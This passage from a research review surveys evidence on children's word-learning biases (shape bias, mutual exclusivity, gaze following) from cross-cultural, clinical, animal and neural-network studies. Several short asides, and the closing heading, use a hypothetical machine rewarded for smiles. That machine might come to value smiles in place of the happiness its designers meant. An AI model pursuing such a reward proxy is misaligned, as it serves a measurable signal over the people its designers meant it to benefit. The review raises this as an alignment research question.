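Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *The origins of the shape bias*, predicted that the bias would be weaker in a society with fewer manufactured goods. They tested the Tsimane', an indigenous farming people in the Bolivian Amazon. Each child saw one solid object, such as an arch covered in yarn, and heard its name. The child then pointed to one of three other objects that shared its shape, material or colour. Each child made only one choice, so earlier choices could not influence it.

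Of 30 American children, 60 per cent matched by shape, 33 per cent by material and 7 per cent by colour. Of 37 Tsimane' children, 32 per cent matched by shape, 43 per cent by material and 24 per cent by colour. Both groups were about five and a half years old on average.

Although the Tsimane' choices are close to what guessing would produce, the children clearly understood that they were looking for some kind of match. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested this by replacing one of the options with an object that had nothing in common with the original. Only 7 per cent of another 42 children chose it, while 64 per cent chose the same material and the rest the same shape. In a similar test with colour and shape, 10 per cent of 30 children chose the unrelated object.

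Adults differed in the same direction. In the United States, 69 per cent chose the same shape, compared with 46 and 41 per cent in two groups of Tsimane' adults. However, the Americans saw photographs online, while the Tsimane' saw real objects, whose materials are easier to notice.

The wording may also have contributed to the difference. The Tsimane' sentence used a word for "one" to indicate that the new word named an object, but many Tsimane' speakers also accept "one" before the name of a substance, so some children may have thought they were learning a word for yarn. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues did not measure how many manufactured objects either group encountered, so they cannot say whether objects, language or customs caused the difference. They think the Tsimane' do sometimes use shape, since the Tsimane' have words for things like canoes and machetes.

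All three options were whole objects, so a child who chose by material might still have taken the word to name a kind of object, defined by its material. The study is therefore good evidence that the shape bias varies in strength between populations, but it shows little about the whole-object bias.

### One, two and three languages

Infants who learn several languages often hear more than one name for the same thing. If children learn mutual exclusivity from the words they know, it should develop later in these infants.

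Byers-Heinlein and Werker (2009), in *Monolingual, bilingual, trilingual*, tested this with 48 infants aged 17 to 18 months, the age at which monolingual infants begin to show the effect. The infants were learning one, two or three languages, with 16 in each group. The study used Halberda's method, with a shoe as the familiar object and "nil" as the new word for the phototube.

| Languages | Change in looking at the named familiar object | Change in looking at the phototube after "nil" |
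|---|---|---|
| One | +12 percentage points | +12 percentage points |
| Two | +7 | +8 |
| Three | +14 | −3 |

The trilingual infants responded to familiar words at least as well as the others, so they could do the task, but they did not connect the new word with the new object. The number of languages predicted the effect, but the size of an infant's English vocabulary did not.

The statistical evidence is modest. The bilingual infants' result fell just short of significance even on a one-sided test (p = 0.057), and the difference between 8 and 12 points is small compared with the variation among infants. The link with the number of languages only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Comparing one language with three gives more convincing evidence than comparing one with two.

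Maturation does not easily explain this pattern, because the infants were the same age. Social reasoning is not an obvious explanation either. Bilingual children often do better than monolingual children in tests of understanding what other people believe, so if mutual exclusivity depends on understanding the speaker, they should show it earlier. Some computer models of word learning also predicted the reverse of this pattern. In those models, the more words a familiar object already has, the less likely it is to receive another.

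Byers-Heinlein and Werker suggest that the structure of a child's vocabulary matters more than its size, an idea they tested in a later study of bilinguals, *Lexicon Structure and the Disambiguation of Novel Words*. Infants who knew names in both languages for many of the same things did not show the disambiguation effect, whereas infants who knew few such pairs did. This fits the idea that infants learn from their own vocabularies whether things usually have one name. Infants may still have an innate preference for one name, but if so, a year and a half of hearing several languages is enough to suppress or delay it.

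### Autistic children

If a constraint depends on reading gaze or intentions, it should be weaker in autistic children, many of whom find both difficult.

Baron-Cohen, Baldwin and Crowson (1997) repeated Baldwin's test in which an adult names one toy while the child is looking at another. Typically developing two-year-olds usually connected the word with the toy the adult was naming, whereas autistic children tended to connect it with the toy they were looking at.

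Allen and Carey (2005), in *The role of inferences about referential intent in word learning*, asked whether children who fail this test can still use mutual exclusivity. They tested 20 autistic children with an average age of 7.8 years, who understood about as many words as a typical child of 23 months. Half of them did not speak. Two groups of 20 typically developing two-year-olds served as comparisons, one for each task.

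| Task | Autistic children | Typically developing two-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult and child look at the same toy: child chooses that toy | 67% | 85% |
| Adult names her own toy: child chooses the adult's toy | 39% | 80% |
| Familiar object and new object: child chooses the new one for a new word | 82% | 79% |

When the adult named her own toy, 19 of the 20 typically developing children looked up at her eyes, but only 3 of 18 autistic children did. The autistic children chose her toy 39 per cent of the time when she had looked at it and 33 per cent of the time when she had looked at theirs, so her gaze made little difference. Yet the same children were as good as the two-year-olds at matching a new word with a new object.

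Allen and Carey conclude that children do not need to reason about a speaker's intentions to show mutual exclusivity. They also suggest that autistic children connect a word with whatever they are looking at themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. The children chose their own toy 64 per cent of the time, which Allen and Carey compare with a chance rate of 25 per cent because there were four objects in the bag. But the children never chose the two familiar objects. If they were choosing only between the two new toys, guessing would give 50 per cent, and 23 choices out of 36 is not clearly better than that.

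The children in this study were about eight years old, so they could have learned mutual exclusivity slowly or by an unusual route. The task also did not rule out a preference for new things. De Marchena and colleagues (2011) partly controlled for that preference in a study of older autistic children and adolescents with good language skills, who still showed mutual exclusivity. Those who understood more words showed it more consistently.

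Younger autistic children do less well. Mathée-Scott, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Mutual Exclusivity and its Relationship to Language Ability in Toddlers*, compared 32 autistic toddlers aged two to three with 26 typically developing children aged 18 to 24 months. The groups scored similarly on a test of non-verbal ability. When they heard a new word, the autistic toddlers were less efficient at looking towards the new object, even when the analysis accounted for age and knowledge of the familiar words. Those with better language showed a stronger tendency to look towards the new object.

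This fits the meta-analysis by Lewis and colleagues, in which children with developmental conditions showed the effect but less strongly than other children of the same age. Mutual exclusivity can evidently develop despite serious difficulty with gaze, but language experience seems to strengthen it. Difficulty with gaze may also slow its development indirectly, because a child who often misses what adults are naming learns fewer words. Hartley, Bird and Monaghan (2019) found that autistic children chose referents for new words as accurately as other children with similar vocabularies, but were less accurate when later remembering the words or applying them to new examples.

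### Blind children

Blind children can't see where a speaker is looking, but they may have no difficulty understanding intentions. Studying them can therefore test whether word learning depends on gaze itself.

Landau and Gleitman (1985) followed the language development of blind children, including a girl called Kelli, who learned a meaning for "look". When told to look at an object, she explored it with her hands, and she distinguished this from merely touching it. When told to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children raised their heads. Kelli had worked out that "look" was about finding out what something is like, and had connected it with the sense she used to do that.

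A larger study by Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) used parents' reports to compare the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though they varied widely. They knew much the same types of words in similar proportions.

The delay suggests that sight helps children learn words, but gaze may not be the main reason. Blind children also cannot see the objects being named, and some have other disabilities. The similar vocabularies show that children can learn the same meanings without seeing where a speaker looks, although gaze is a useful cue to what the speaker means. For example, a parent can put a cup into a child's hands while naming it, and the child can learn from touch, sound and the rest of the sentence.

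### Dogs that know the names of toys

If an animal without language follows a constraint, the constraint probably does not require a mechanism that evolved for words. Most of the relevant evidence comes from a few exceptional dogs.

Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) studied Rico, a border collie who knew the names of more than 200 objects. They placed a new object among seven familiar ones, and Rico's owner asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new object in 7 of 10 sessions. Four weeks later, he still picked out the right object from among familiar objects and other new ones in 3 of 6 sessions.

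Markman and Abelev (2004) objected that Rico might have just liked new objects. He had usually fetched a familiar object first when asked for one, so he didn't always go straight for the new one, but a preference for new objects could still have influenced him when he didn't know the word. Bloom objected that Rico may have understood "sock" only as a command to fetch a sock, whereas a child who knows the word can use it to talk about socks in many ways.

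Later work suggests that choosing the right object for a new name and remembering that name are separate in dogs, as they may be in children. Fugazza and colleagues (2021) found that two dogs could learn a toy's name after hearing it only four times while playing with their owners. When the dogs had to find the new toy by exclusion, they chose it but did not learn its name.

Dogs also seem to extend names differently from children. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) taught new words to Gable, another border collie, then offered him objects that differed from the originals in shape, size or texture. After brief experience with a word, he extended it to objects of a similar size, and after longer experience, to objects with a similar texture. He did not use shape at either stage. Size and texture matter to an animal that picks things up in its mouth, so this could reflect a dog's body and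 experience as much as its brain. One dog is also too few to generalize from.

In a study by Fugazza and colleagues (2025), dogs learned one word for toys they tugged and another for toys they fetched. The toys in each group did not look alike. The owners then played with new toys in the same two ways without naming them. When the owners later used one of the words to ask for a toy, the dogs tended to choose one they had played with in the matching way. Dogs can therefore group things by more than appearance, although these groups were based on what the dogs did with the toys and may not be kinds of object.

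Dror, Fugazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether such dogs could learn from conversations between people. The dogs watched their owner talk to someone else about a new toy, and most of them later fetched it by name. They could also learn the name when the owner put the toy out of sight before saying it. Children can do both at about 18 months. Like the children in Baldwin's bucket experiment, the dogs might have understood what the speaker was talking about, or might have connected the word with a place or a recent event.

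These dogs are very unusual, since most dogs fail to learn the names of toys even after months of training. They show that a brain without language can match new words with new objects and extend words to new examples, but not that children do these things in the same way. People have also spent thousands of years breeding dogs to cooperate with humans, so dogs may have social abilities that other animals lack.

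Gaze following is more widespread. Tomasello, Call and Hare (1998) found that chimpanzees and four species of monkey looked where another member of their species was looking. Gaze following therefore cannot depend on language, but these animals could have learned it, as human infants could have.

### Which constraints are innate?

None of these comparisons settles what is innate, because every child grows up with solid objects and other people. The case for an innate starting point is strongest for object perception, which appears within months of birth and guides word learning in languages with different grammars. It is weakest for the shape bias, which varies between populations and which researchers have produced by training.

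The table combines these comparisons with the evidence on age from earlier experiments.

| Constraint | Age of onset | Dependence on experience | When social skill is impaired | Other species | Best-supported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-object bias | Infants track objects by about 4 months; children apply this to words by 22 months | Does not require count and mass nouns; effect of early experience with objects unknown | Little direct evidence | Fetching tasks cannot test it, because a dog can only fetch whole objects | Object perception is probably innate or learned very early; a separate rule for words is unproven |
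| Taxonomic bias | By 17 months for similar-looking things | Children must learn which kinds exist and how broad they are | Little direct evidence | A few dogs extend words to toys with the same use | Undecided |
| Shape bias | Usually around age 2; by 19 months with training | Strong: varies with training, language and population | Often weaker in autistic children | Absent in the one dog tested | Mostly learned |
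| Mutual exclusivity | About 16 to 17 months | Grows with vocabulary; weaker or later with several languages | Survives, but weaker in autistic toddlers | Some dogs choose the new object, perhaps because it is new | At least partly learned; may build on a general preference for one-to-one pairs |
| Gaze following, a basis for joint attention | About 6 to 12 months | Improves gradually, as learning through reward would predict | Autistic children often fail to use gaze to learn words | Common in primates | Probably learned, with help from an innate interest in faces |
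| Intent-reading | About 18 to 24 months in word-learning tasks | Unclear, because the tasks also allow simpler strategies | Often impaired in autism | Disputed in dogs | Undecided; probably builds on simpler abilities |

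## Recordings of everyday naming, and models that learn from such data

In most of the experiments so far, an adult named one of a few objects in a quiet room. If parents usually make their meaning obvious outside the laboratory, children could manage with few built-in constraints. To find out how ambiguous everyday naming is, researchers have recorded parents talking to their children in everyday life and in play. They have also trained computer models on such recordings, because they know exactly which assumptions a model starts with.

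### Guessing words from silent video

Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, asked adults to guess words from videos of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months. Each clip lasted 40 seconds and had no sound except a beep when the parent said the word to be guessed. An adult who can't hear the rest of the sentence is in roughly the same position as an infant who can't understand it. The 288 clips covered the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that occurred most often in the recordings.

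The 37 adults correctly guessed only 17 per cent of the nouns and 6 per cent of the verbs, according to Gleitman and Trueswell. Only 7 per cent of the clips were clear enough for at least half the viewers to guess the word. For 90 per cent of the clips, fewer than a third of the guesses were right. Preschool children who took a shorter version of the test also found the clear clips easier, getting 53 per cent right on those and 22 per cent on the unclear ones.

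All the clear clips were of nouns for whole objects, such as "bag", "ball" and "horse". This may help explain why such nouns are common among children's first words. The adults already knew plenty of verbs, but the scenes rarely showed which one the parent was using. In an earlier study by Gillette and colleagues (1999), adults guessed verbs better when they could read the parent's sentence with nonsense words in place of the real ones, as in "The florp blepped the dax". Gleitman and Trueswell conclude that children may learn verbs later because they first have to learn some grammar, not because they lack the concepts. However, adults may share children's preference for whole objects, which would also make object names easier to guess.

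### What toddlers see

The adults in this study watched from across the room, and *Seeking Meaning* (2025) points out that young children see something quite different. Yu and Smith (2012), in *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, recorded the child's own view. Six parents and their infants, who were about 18 months old, wore small cameras on their foreheads. Each pair played at a table with nine unfamiliar toys, three at a time. The parents knew the toys' made-up names but did not know the infants would be tested on them.

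Infants often held one toy so close that it dominated their view. Yu and Smith counted a toy as dominant if it filled at least 3 per cent of the image and was larger than the other visible toys combined. By this measure, one toy dominated more than 60 per cent of the infants' images but only 12 per cent of the parents'. Smith, Yu and Pereira describe the same difference between toddlers and parents in *Not your mother's view*.

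After the play session, an experimenter tested each name twice, with three toys to choose from. If a name counts as learned only when the infant looked at the right toy both times, the infants learned an average of 5.5 of the nine names, compared with about one expected from guessing. Surprisingly, parents had said the learned names less often than the others, 4.5 times versus 6.5.

Learning depended more on what the infant saw when the parent said the name. The named toy filled an average of 6.3 per cent of the infant's image when the infant went on to learn the name, and 3.9 per cent when the infant did not. For learned names, the toy already looked larger than the other toys about three seconds before the parent named it, so parents seem to have named what the infant was already examining.

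Evidence from only six pairs is limited, and it does not show that a clear view causes learning. An infant who likes a toy may both hold it close and remember its name. *A bottom-up view of toddler word learning* (Pereira, Smith and Yu, 2014) found a similar link between uncluttered views and learning, but again during play with toys. Gleitman and Trueswell object that toy play makes naming look clearer than it usually is. At home, parents also talk during meals and baths, and they use many words that do not name objects.

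A close-up view also only helps a learner choose between objects. It would have helped the machine that was rewarded for smiles ignore the furniture, but not distinguish smiles from happiness, because both belong to the person it is looking at.

### One guess or many

Children hear most words more than once, so they may not need to work out a word's meaning the first time they hear it. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested whether infants can combine evidence from several ambiguous occasions. They showed 55 infants aged 12 or 14 months a series of slides, each with two coloured shapes, and played two made-up words with each slide. No single slide indicated which word went with which shape.

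The infants saw 30 slides in less than four minutes and heard six words. Each word occurred on ten slides, always with the shape it named. Each of the other shapes appeared on only about two of those ten slides. In the test, infants heard one word and saw two shapes, and 46 of the 55 looked longer on average at the correct one. At each age, the preference was statistically reliable for four of the six words.

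Infants can evidently use information from several occasions, but this experiment does not show how. They might keep a rough count of how often each word occurs with each shape. Smith and Yu accept that infants might instead guess a meaning and change it when it turns out to be wrong. Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, argue for a simple version of this procedure:

1. On first hearing a word, the learner picks one meaning that fits the scene and does not remember the alternatives.
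2. On hearing the word again, the learner checks whether that meaning fits the new scene, and keeps it if it does.
3. If it does not fit, the learner drops it and picks another meaning from the new scene.

A learner who did this and never forgot a guess would do very well in Smith and Yu's task. The first guess has a 1/2 chance of being right. If it is wrong, the guessed shape will be missing from the word's next slide about four times in five, and the learner's new guess will then be right half the time. So on each later slide, a learner with a wrong guess has about a 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.4 chance of switching to the right one. After ten slides, the chance of still being wrong is 0.5 × 0.6⁹, or about half a per cent. Counting would also lead to the right answer, so we cannot tell which procedure infants used from what they know at the end.

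Medina and colleagues therefore recorded every guess. In their second experiment, 64 adults tried to work out what 12 made-up words meant. Each word replaced a common noun in five silent clips, and the clips for different words were mixed together. Some participants saw one clear clip and four unclear ones for each word, and the researchers varied when the clear clip came. In a third experiment, 35 other adults had a break of one to three days just before the clear clip.

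| When the clear clip came | Correct on the clear clip | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66% | 37% |
| Third | 39% | 9% |
| Fifth | 22% | 10% |
| Third, after a break | 45% | 17% |
| Fifth, after a break | 47% | 18% |

If people counted and compared all the evidence, the order should have made no difference by the end. But people who saw the clear clip first did much better. Those who saw only unclear clips did not improve at all. Early wrong guesses seem to have got in the way, because people did much better on a clear fifth clip after a break of a day or more. (The other improvements after a break were too small to be statistically reliable.)

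People also seemed to forget the meanings they had not chosen. Trueswell and colleagues report that people who guessed wrong on one clip were right on the next 11 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 9 per cent for people who saw only that clip. This was true even when the previous clip had been clear to most viewers. If people had remembered several possible meanings, the correct one should often have been among them.

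Trueswell and colleagues then tested adults with simple pictures instead of videos. The participants' choices and eye movements again gave no sign that they remembered more than one meaning. Wang, Luo and Li conclude in *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning* that children also remember a single meaning when it is clear what the word refers to. None of these studies tested infants as young as Smith and Yu's.

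The video results may also depend on the camera's viewpoint. Yurovsky, Smith and Yu (2013) repeated the experiment with ambiguous clips filmed from a toddler's head, and this time adults improved as they saw more of them. Schoener, Johnson and Suanda (2025), in *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events*, suggest that the scoring may also have missed some learning. Medina and colleagues gave no credit for "pear" when the answer was "apple", although someone who guesses "pear" has learned something.

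Schoener and colleagues showed adults pages from children's picture books with the text removed. A made-up word replaced an ordinary word, such as "apple", that had appeared on each page. The researchers had already checked that the pictures did not make the word obvious. After several pages, participants tried to name the exact meaning and usually failed. They then chose which of two new pages was more likely to contain the word. Even people who had failed to name the meaning chose correctly more often than chance.

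People can therefore learn roughly what a word means from ambiguous scenes, for example that it has to do with kitchens and food. This weakens the claim that only the rare clear occasions matter, although a picture book is not much like a busy kitchen, and the participants were again adults. A rough meaning is a good start for a child, who will hear the word many more times. It would be less reassuring in a machine that had learned what to value, because a machine with only a rough idea of happiness might value smiles instead.

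### Three Dalmatians

A learner who considers several meanings for a word needs a way to judge how strongly each example supports each meaning. Bayesian models give each meaning a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before any examples. The learner multiplies this by the probability of getting those examples if the meaning were correct, then compares the results across meanings.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, used this method to explain how children decide how broad a word's meaning is. Suppose an adult points to three Dalmatians and calls each one a "fep". Both "Dalmatian" and "dog" fit all three examples, but if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that the adult had picked only Dalmatians.

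The size principle puts a number on this coincidence. If the adult picks examples at random from the things the word covers, then

P(examples | meaning) = (1 / number of things covered)ⁿ,

where n is the number of examples. Imagine a small world with 50 dogs, of which 5 are Dalmatians. The probability of picking any particular Dalmatian is 1/5 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1/50 if it means "dog". One example therefore favours "Dalmatian" by 10 to 1, and three examples favour it by (50/5)³, or 1,000 to 1.

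A child may still think "dog" more likely at first, perhaps because dogs form a more natural group. The table's figures are for a child who starts out thinking "dog" 20 times as likely as "Dalmatian".

| Dalmatians called "fep" | If the adult picks examples of feps | If the adult names whatever turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "dog" favoured 2 to 1 | "dog" favoured 20 to 1 |
| 2 | "Dalmatian" favoured 5 to 1 | "dog" favoured 20 to 1 |
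| 3 | "Dalmatian" favoured 50 to 1 | "dog" favoured 20 to 1 |

The last column shows why it matters how the examples came about. Suppose the adult and child are out for a walk, and the adult says whether each thing they pass is a fep. They happen to pass three Dalmatians. The chance of passing them doesn't depend on what "fep" means, and the adult would call them feps on either meaning, so the examples are equally likely under both and the odds don't change. The child can still learn by exclusion, since a poodle called a "fep" would rule out "Dalmatian".

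Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and preschoolers were less willing to extend a new word to other kinds of dog after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, much as the size principle predicts. Spencer and colleagues (2011) questioned this result because the effect disappeared when they showed the examples one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018) then ran 12 experiments with 600 people and found the effect whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. They traced the disagreement mainly to the order of the trials.

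In *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether it matters who chooses the examples of a new word. In one group, the experimenter picked three similar objects and named them. In the other, the experimenter named one object, and the learners picked two more and were told that these had the same name. Both groups could end up with the same three examples, but people interpreted the word more narrowly when the experimenter had chosen them all. This is hard to explain if learners only count which words go with which objects, but it makes sense if they also consider why they are seeing these examples.

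Everyday speech also only roughly fits the assumption that examples are picked at random. A family with a Dalmatian may call it "dog" hundreds of times. A child who treated each use as a separate random pick would be almost certain that "dog" meant "Dalmatian", or even just that one animal. Children need to recognise that most of these examples involve the same dog, and that the family talks about it because it lives with them.

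Like the adult on the walk, a fixed reward rule doesn't choose examples to show what is meant. The smile detector responds to whatever the machine meets, so three rewarded visits by smiling, happy people are no evidence of whether the designers meant something narrow or broad. The designers could choose the situations themselves, but this would help only if the machine took into account that someone had chosen them, as people did in Xu and Tenenbaum's study.

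Mollica and Piantadosi (2021), in *Logical word learning*, applied similar ideas to words for relatives. Their model is biased toward simple definitions and is built on the assumption that speakers choose examples from the word's true meaning. It learned kinship words from English, Turkish, Pukapuka and Yanomamö. While learning, it used some words too narrowly and others too broadly, as children do, although they had not designed it to make these mistakes.

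The model also reproduced a change that Frank Keil had observed in children. Children of about five and a half are more willing than nine-year-olds to accept that a nice old man who is no relation is a grandpa. Older children are more willing to accept that a parent's evil father is one. Niceness and old age usually go with being a grandfather, so a definition based on them works well at first. The model's definition moved towards the family relationship as it learned from more realistic examples. A learner would need a similar shift to move from "smiling" to "happy", but the smile detector would not cause it.

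### Working out the speaker's meaning and learning the biases

Xu and Tenenbaum's learner is given the object the speaker means and only has to work out how broadly the word applies. In *Using speakers' referential intentions to model early cross-situational word learning*, Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) built a model that also has to identify the object. They used two recordings of mothers playing with their infants, along with a list of the objects in view during each remark.

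Such remarks can be ambiguous. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* (2018) gives an example in which a caregiver says "The kitty-cat go meow meow" while a baby, a Big Bird, a rattle and a book are also in view. That project's researchers marked by hand which object the caregiver and child were both attending to, whereas Frank and colleagues' model has to infer the object from the words.

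Their model assumes that a speaker first decides which objects to talk about and then chooses words, only some of which refer to those objects. To judge a possible vocabulary, the model considers every choice that the speaker could have made:

P(words | objects, vocabulary) = Σ P(words | intended objects, vocabulary) × P(intended objects | objects in view),

where the sum covers all the possible sets of intended objects, including none. The model prefers vocabularies that make the mother's remarks likely and that do not contain more words than necessary. It therefore has a good way to deal with words like "the". A model that only counts how often words and objects occur together may attach "the" to something, because "the" is heard so often. Frank and colleagues' model can treat it as a word that doesn't refer to any object.

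About two thirds of the word meanings their model learned were correct, a much higher share than for the simpler counting models they compared it with. The model also matched new words with unnamed objects, even though it had no rule that each object has only one name. As in the earlier example of "dax" and "zot", this works because speakers would probably have already used a second name for a familiar object if it had one.

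These results support the idea that working out what a speaker means can help children learn words. But the model receives a list of whole objects, so it cannot show how children avoid meanings such as "ear" or "hopping". It is also built to assume that speakers refer to things, which an infant might have to learn.

Some biases could be learned from experience. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) explained how in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. An overhypothesis is a belief about which other hypotheses are likely to be true. The term comes from Nelson Goodman, whose example used bags of marbles. If you empty several bags and find that the marbles within each bag are all the same colour, you will expect the same of the next bag. Drawing one blue marble from it is then enough to suggest that the rest are blue.

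The shape bias could develop in the same way. In the training study by Smith and colleagues, toddlers learned four names, each for a pair of objects with the same shape. Suppose objects come in ten equally common shapes. If names had nothing to do with shape, each pair would match by chance one time in ten, and all four pairs would match one time in 10,000. If names always went with shape, all four pairs would match, so the four names favour the general rule by 10,000 to 1. Kemp and colleagues' model learned a shape bias from training like this.

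Children's real experience is messier, so they would need more names to become this confident. The model also does not explain where their ideas of shape and colour come from.

### Learning words from one child's video

Bayesian models usually work with objects and categories that researchers have already identified, whereas a neural network can start from the images themselves. A neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, and training changes them little by little to improve the network's performance on some task.

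Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network received still images from the video and transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Through contrastive learning, it learned to give a high score to an image and a remark that occurred together and a low score to pairs that did not. It had no rule that words refer to whole objects or that each object has only one name, and it did not reason about the speaker.

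To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four images from the child's recordings. For 22 common words, it chose the right image about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With pictures of separate objects on a plain background, it was right only about 35 per cent of the time. The model had learned something that applied to new examples, but its knowledge depended heavily on how things looked in this child's home.

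Vong and Lake (2025) later repeated the work with more than 500 hours of recordings from all three children in the same collection, this time using software to transcribe the speech. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned the meanings of words, so the first result was not peculiar to one family, although what the networks learned varied from child to child. Ke and colleagues (2025) examined the original network and found parts that responded to visual concepts whose names it had never learned. This fits the view that a learner can form concepts first and attach words to them later.

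These networks show that everyday experience contains enough information to learn some word meanings without special constraints. At least for common words for visible things, this weakens the argument that children must have such constraints because they could not learn word meanings otherwise.

But the recordings may already include some of the help children get from their own biases. The camera pointed wherever the child's head did, and Yu and Smith found that toddlers bring interesting objects close and that parents name them. If children have an innate interest in faces or moving objects, that interest will have affected what the camera recorded. The network could then benefit from it without having it. A fairer test would train a network that had to choose where to look.

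The network also had advantages that children lack, since it received words already separated from one another and could go through the same recordings many times. But its 61 hours of recordings covered only about 1 per cent of the time the child was awake during those months, and it could not touch anything or ask questions.

### Mutual exclusivity in neural networks

Children tend to match a new word with an unnamed object, which gives researchers a useful test for networks that have no rule for doing so. In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, Gandhi and Lake (2020) found that standard networks did not have this tendency. They trained networks to match each familiar input with its own label, leaving some inputs and labels unused. When they then presented a new input, the networks' outputs strongly favored the familiar labels.

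This happens because such networks usually divide their confidence among all the possible labels, so each time training raises the score of the correct label, it lowers the scores of the others. The score of a label that is never correct during training only falls. By the time the network sees something new, it has learned that the unused labels are always wrong, whereas a child would expect one of them to be right.

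Networks can learn to work out a word's meaning by elimination. Lake (2019) trained a network on many small vocabularies in turn, changing the words' meanings each time but always giving each word its own meaning. The network could then work out the last word in a vocabulary it had not seen before. It had learned a rule that held across vocabularies, like the learner who has emptied many bags of marbles.

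Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025), in *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, found the effect in networks that had no such special training. The researchers used contrastive learning to train the networks to match spoken words with pictures of 13 kinds of thing, such as cats and clocks, and then tested them with 19 new kinds. In each test, a network was given a new spoken word and chose between a picture of the new thing and a picture of a familiar one, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

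| Test language | Trained on that language only | Trained on two languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66.2% | 65.7% with French, 63.5% with Dutch |
| French | 67.6% | 66.8% with English, 69.4% with Dutch |
| Dutch | 67.3% | 63.5% with English, 65.7% with French |

All the networks preferred the new object. In five of the six comparisons, the preference was slightly weaker in networks trained on two languages, which resembles the results with bilingual infants. But the differences were small, and the scores varied by one or two points when the researchers repeated the training.

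The effect seems to come from how the network arranges what it has learned. It represents each word and picture as a point in space, and training moves matching words and pictures closer together and mismatched ones farther apart. Familiar words and pictures end up in tight groups far from one another. New words and pictures don't belong to any group, so they tend to fall between the groups. A new word is therefore usually closer to a new picture than to a familiar one, even though the network has never learned that they go together.

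Gandhi and Lake's networks had no built-in rule about names either, but they did the reverse, probably because they learn differently. They had a fixed list of labels and learned never to use some of them, whereas a network that compares positions has no such list. So whether a bias appears without anyone building it in can depend on details of the learning algorithm that seem unrelated to it. This matters to anyone who hopes that a brain-like AGI will pick up helpful biases by itself.

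The speech networks show that a learner does not need an innate rule of one name per object to behave as if it had one. Children may still have such a rule, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Children also do things these networks have not been shown to do, such as taking account of whether two names belong to different languages. Before the experiment, the networks' visual and speech components had already learned from large collections of unlabelled pictures and recordings.

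By the same reasoning, the failure of Gandhi and Lake's networks shows only that one common way of training a network does not produce the bias, not that the bias is innate in children. To learn more about children, researchers need to compare details such as when the effect appears, how it grows with vocabulary and what mistakes learners make along the way.

Larger networks trained on pictures and text do not necessarily show a stronger effect. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, gave several such models pictures of rooms containing familiar objects and a strange computer-generated one. They then asked each model to find the "dax". They scored only the cases in which the model had recognised the familiar objects:

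score = (new object chosen − familiar object chosen) / (new object chosen + familiar object chosen).

A score of 1 means the model always chose the new object over a familiar one, and −1 means it always chose the familiar one. With one familiar object in the room, the best model, CogVLM, scored 0.47, so it chose the new object in about 74 per cent of cases. Three of the six models scored slightly below zero. With two familiar objects, CogVLM's score fell to 0.05 and the other five models scored below zero.

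Part of what Thai and colleagues describe as a sharp decline comes from how they calculated the score. A model that picked an object at random would score 0 with one familiar object and −0.33 with two. CogVLM therefore still scored above chance, and F-LMM, at −0.29, was close to it. The other four scored below chance, which means they chose familiar objects more often than random picking would. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed to mark any object nearly 90 per cent of the time, which may be a sensible response to a meaningless word. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

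The models improved when the question listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". The list makes it clear that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which a child has to work out alone.

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, tested whether language models could learn from words alone, without pictures, to expect different objects to have different names. He trained 45 small models, which varied in size and length of training, to predict the next word in about four million words that adults had said to children. He then gave them beginnings such as "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a" and measured the probability they assigned to each noun as the next word. A model that had learned this expectation should have assigned "ball" a lower probability after the second sentence.

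Naming the ball made "ball" more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model's size and training. On average, the word became about 1.8 times as likely in the largest models with the most training, and more than four times as likely in some of the smaller ones. The models had learned how adults talk to children. In this collection, a test noun used by an adult has a 36 per cent chance of coming up again within three sentences, and adults hardly ever mention two of these nouns in the same sentence.

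A further test shows how easily a model can appear to have the bias. When Cacioli used made-up words, the models sometimes preferred a new word to a familiar one, as mutual exclusivity would predict. But they did this more often when the text mentioned no familiar object, in 6 cases out of 8 compared with fewer than 3. Since there was no familiar object to rule out in those cases, the preference arose because one made-up word made other made-up words seem more likely.

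Cacioli suggests that a learner may need things for words to refer to, such as pictures, before mutual exclusivity can develop. The earlier successes fit this suggestion, since those models all had pictures or some other set of objects to choose from. But his main test measures whether a model expects a known word again, whereas children are tested on what a new word means. The models with pictures also differed from his in many other ways, and nobody has yet added pictures to one of his language models while keeping everything else the same.

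## The theory of how a hard-coded reward attaches to a learned concept

Cacioli's language models and the networks trained on video learned from data that contained words, but a reward contains no words. The designers of the smile-rewarded machine could not write "happiness" into its reward. In Byrnes's model, the brain's innate rewards cannot refer to happiness either, yet most people come to care whether others are happy. Byrnes has tried to work out how that happens.

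### Concepts without an address

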